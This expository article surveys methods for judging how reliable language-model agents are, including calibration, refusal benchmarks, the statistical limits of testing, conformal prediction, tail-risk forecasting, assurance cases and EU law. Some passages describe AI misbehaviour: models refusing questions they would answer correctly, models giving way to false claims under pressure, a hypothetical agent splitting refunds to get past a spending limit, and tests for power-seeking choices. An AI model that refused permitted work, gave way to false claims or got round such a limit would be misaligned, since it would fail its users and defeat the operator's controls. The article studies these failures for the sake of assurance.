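Another option is to train the model to state its confidence as a number and let the operator choose the threshold later. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer given at confidence p and −p² for a wrong one, which is one point for being right minus the Brier penalty. On questions that a model gets right 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.64 if it states 80% confidence and 0.60 if it states 100%, so overstating confidence lowers the reward.

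Models can also decline to answer too often. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a model that answers from retrieved documents and found a calibration error of 0.318. The model gave many wrong answers with over 80% confidence, but it also sometimes said "I don't know" to questions that it nearly always got right when it answered. The proposed training therefore varies the reward for declining according to how well the model does on each question. These experiments mostly use questions with checkable answers, and it is still unclear how well the training works for agents that act over many steps.

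### Evidence from current models

In their comparison of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks of GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to hand over their difficult cases, because the handover is useful only if discrimination is good. The airline result is also uncertain because there were only 26 tasks. A strong model fails few of them, so its discrimination score depends on a handful of failures.

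Their overall score for predictability is based on the Brier score, which can improve just because accuracy rises. A model that always gives its average success rate as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 95% (lower is better), but in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A rise in the overall score is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at spotting their errors.

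*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. This rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. On the net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

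If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got 22% of the questions wrong, about two thirds of those it did not get right. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Roughly one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Someone who can check answers easily may still prefer Fable because it got more questions right. Argon is not among the top three on the net score despite its 4%, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

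The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed on an earlier, easier set of questions was 17%. The two sets are not directly comparable, but the drop to 4% suggests that developers can teach models to decline to answer if they make it a priority.

Everyday chatbot answers are harder to score. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate. Sampling may miss errors like these, because a chatbot that has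 learned an old rule can repeat it every time.

Confidence can also shift during a conversation. University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) reports on seven models that faced repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, and all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. Four corrected every error when given a second chance. The models range from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and have all long been surpassed, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models accept false statements under pressure. They are still a reason to measure confidence in long conversations as well as on single questions.

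### Costs, unfamiliar cases and a test in use

Declining to answer can make a model less useful. In the *Nature* experiment, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so users lost about one right answer in seven. For a business, each needless handover takes up staff time, and an agent that hands over half of its requests may not be worth running. Confidence estimates can also come too late. Rabanser and colleagues asked for them after the task was finished, when an agent may already have paid out the wrong refund.

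Confidence estimates are also least reliable on cases unlike those that developers tested, which is where people need them most. Farquhar and colleagues trained a detector on one set of questions and found that it did worse on others. Semantic entropy held up better because it needs no training examples, but it cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as when a shop shortens its refund period and its agent always applies the old one.

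A convincing trial would run in live service. The operator would fix the threshold in advance, record the agent's confidence before each irreversible action, and have staff check a random sample of the requests the agent handled alone, as well as those it passed on. At an error rate of 0.4%, that sample would need thousands of requests. The trial should also span at least one policy change and one model update. If the agent passes on a tenth of its requests and these consistently contain most of the errors, staff can rely on its signals. If they contain only about a tenth, the signals are no better than choosing requests at random.

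## The case for guarantees from outside the model

Even if a refund agent scores well on every test, a shop may have too little reason to rely on it. The tests may have been too small, or the customers may have changed since. Many safety engineers therefore want assurance that doesn't depend on trusting the model: statistical upper bounds on how often it fails, simple software that restricts what it can do, and a written argument that independent reviewers have tried to refute.

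### How much testing can show

If a system fails with probability p on each use, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of n trials without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 such trials. If staff take two minutes to check each one, the checking takes 10,000 hours. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

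The trials must also be separate draws from the operational profile. Running 1,000 requests 300 times each does not amount to 300,000 trials, because the agent may fail on requests that nobody included. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to become confident in the repaired software is to run it for a long time again. The same applies to a language model after its provider updates it.

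Aviation shows how far testing can fall short. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of at least one such error in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

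Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion from a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait is 114,155 years with ten copies running around the clock, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

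Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289, and 70 times when it reached 1,054.

Regulators have approved such systems anyway. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Approval in such cases has to rest partly on other evidence, such as the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If all n of a developer's earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which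 is about 92% after ten successes out of ten.

Most uses of language models need far less reliability than aviation does. A shop may well accept one wrong refund in 1,000, and supporting that rate takes 3,000 trials without an error, which is a practical number to run. The limits of testing are a serious obstacle for claims about very rare and very damaging failures, such as an agent deleting a company's main database.

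### Adding a second check

An obvious remedy is to have something else check the agent's work, but how much this helps depends on how often the two fail together. If an agent and a checking model each go wrong on 1% of requests, independently, both go wrong on only 0.01%. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft software, where separate teams write versions of a program and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, the vote would be wrong about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

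An agent and its checker are unlikely to err independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each errs on 0.1% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. Each then errs on about 1.1% of requests overall. Even if their errors are independent within the easy and hard groups, both err on the same request about 0.1% of the time, which is about eight times as often as full independence predicts. Language models trained on similar text probably share many hard cases.

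A very simple check can avoid this problem. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system that pairs a complex part, which will sometimes fail, with a part so simple that it may contain no faults. This design makes the calculation easy, because the chance that both parts fail is at most the chance that the complex part fails multiplied by the chance that the simple part contains any fault. If an agent tries to exceed its refund limit on one request in 1,000, and reviewers put the chance of a fault in the limit's few lines of code at 1%, the chance that a request leads to an excessive refund is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid because faultless code stops hard cases as well as easy ones. But such simple code can only enforce rules that are easy to state, such as a ban on £5,000 refunds, and can't tell whether the shop owes a customer £30.

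### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate within a chosen limit. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into categories such as refund, exchange and complaint, and the shop wants a shortlist that omits the right category at most 10% of the time. Staff label 99 messages. Each message gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the right category, so a high score means the model did badly. The shop takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If this is 0.7, the shortlist for a new message contains every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

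In general, with n examples and an error limit α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new message comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it does not exceed the threshold. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces long shortlists. The 90% figure is an average over possible batches of examples, and the true success rate for any one batch of 99 typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points.

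Free text has no list of categories to choose from, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, removed doubtful claims until the guarantee held. GPT-4 answered a question, split its answer into separate claims, and scored each claim by how many of five fresh answers also contained it. For each checked answer, the researchers found the lowest cutoff that removed all the false claims. They took the appropriate quantile of these cutoffs and deleted every claim that scored below it from new answers. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, this removed his date of birth but kept his newspaper career.

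With a target of 80%, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, and the method kept about half of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked only 50 answers for each type of task, and the method removes many more claims on harder material. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical answers with a target of 90%, and it kept 2% of the claims. Their own method kept 50% at that target and 30% at a target of 95%. It takes a weighted average of ratings from three models and judges the remaining claims together, whereas the older method depends on the single false claim that looked most plausible.

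An answer with every claim removed contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this can matter for GPT-6 Luna, a recent model that searched for evidence before answering. At a 95% target on one set of real search queries, only 17% of questions still got an answer. Of those answers, 89% were fully supported by evidence, compared with 65% without filtering. An answer that a user received therefore had an 11% chance of containing an unsupported claim, even though the system as a whole met its target. The filtering was this severe partly because the sample was small. With 30 examples and a 5% error limit, the formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, so one confident mistake sets it for every question.

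### When the average hides failures, or the conditions change

An average of 90% can mean 98% on easy cases and 82% on hard ones, if the two are equally common. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found gaps of this kind when they applied one threshold to eight subjects. With a target of 80%, a small Google model reached 88% on films but only 65% on artworks. They then trained a small network to predict from each prompt how strict the threshold should be, which brought the figures to 80% on films and 81% on artworks. Both versions removed roughly four in five claims overall, but the second removed more from artworks and fewer from films.

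Noh and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group of questions. This gives a guarantee for each group, but somebody must choose the groups in advance and check enough examples in every one. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual answer without further assumptions.

The guarantee also fails if use differs from the checked examples, even when only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory. Across eight small models with a target of 90%, the shortlist contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for the checked examples. When the settings differed, the average fell to 64%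 and the worst case to 51%. A low temperature makes the model's probabilities more extreme, so a right answer that already had a low probability can drop below a cutoff set at a higher temperature.

They fix this by computing a threshold for every setting the operator might use and applying the most cautious one. This works only for the settings they included, and it makes shortlists longer. When the mix of requests changes, Noh and colleagues resample the checked examples to resemble the new requests. In a test that set thresholds on easy questions and then used hard ones, success rates without resampling ranged from 65% to 77% across three risk groups, against a target of 80%. Resampling raised the range to 75% to 84%, although one group did slightly worse. Resampling cannot help when the right answers change. If a shop shortens its refund period, for example, last month's labels are wrong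 and staff have to check new examples.

### Bounds and forecasts for rare failures

Certification by sampling starts with an exactly specified family of prompts, such as every combination of 50 wordings, 200 products and 30 purchase dates. Evaluators draw prompts from it at random, run the model on them, and compute a confidence interval for the failure rate over the whole family. If 5 of 250 prompts fail, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65% to 4.6%. The interval is valid for any model, but it applies only to prompts in the family, and customers may use wordings the family doesn't include.

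The family can also be repeated runs of a single prompt, which vary because of the model's random choices. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models, up to 10,000 times each. These requests concern misuse, but the results show what a single run can miss. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests when it answered each once, and to 18% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For each of the other 82%, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of harmful answers.

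Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure rare failures, including invented facts and flattery, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original is to produce the same text, relative to the copy. If the copy is 100 times as likely to produce it, the failure counts as a hundredth of one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, but the method gives no certified upper limit and can miss a kind of failure that the altered copy rarely produces. Harmless rewording sometimes changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a bound for one wording is weak evidence about another.

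Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures on untested requests. They estimate each test request's probability, p, of producing the failure and extrapolate from the ten highest. In their model, −ln p for the worst request in n shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces the failure once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst request in 100,000 should produce the failure about 1.7% of the time.

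When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their misuse tests. In tests of ordinary use, they gave a model many different standing instructions and tested whether it would choose actions such as seeking power. The forecast probabilities in these tests were off by 0.05 on average. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, that the test is large enough to reach the tail, and that the tail continues smoothly. A rare fault with its own cause, such as a mishandled leap day, breaks the last assumption. A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding where to test more, but too large to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

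### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines such evidence into an argument that someone else can check. Suppose a shop's agent handles 9,000 refund requests a month on its own, and the claim is that its wrong refunds will cost less than £500 a month on average. The argument is that each mistake costs at most £50, because payment software blocks larger refunds unless a member of staff approves them, and that the agent makes mistakes on fewer than 0.1% of requests. Nine such mistakes a month would cost £450. The evidence is the limit's code and its tests, a random sample of 3,000 recent requests in which staff found no wrong refunds, and records showing that the agent version sampled is the one now in service.

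Several discoveries would defeat this case. The agent might split a £200 refund into four payments of £50, so that the limit never applies. The sample might come entirely from before Christmas, when customers return different things. Staff might approve large refunds without reading them, or the people who checked the sample might have used an old version of the policy. The best reason for writing the argument down is that none of these problems would show up in the agent's test score.

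Critics reply that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, has raised this problem of confirmation bias. In 2006, for example, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger.

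Defenders of assurance cases, such as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, want authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. Independent reviewers can then challenge the case. This seems right, but it depends on reviewers who have the time to find problems and the power to delay a launch. A team that wants to launch can be as selective in listing doubts as in making its argument.

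Operators could test whether outside guarantees are reliable by recording each predicted limit before launch and checking a random sample of live cases afterwards. Limits stated at 95% confidence should be too low in no more than about 5% of deployments. If they are too low much more often, the most likely reason is that the tests don't match real use, and larger tests of the same kind would not help.

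### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, they must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its interactions with people and other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

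*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The article gives no figures, so technical standards have to define "appropriate". The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on accuracy and robustness. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. Among existing international standards, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring classifier performance, the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the structure of an assurance case. None of these three sets an acceptable failure rate for an agent built on a language model.
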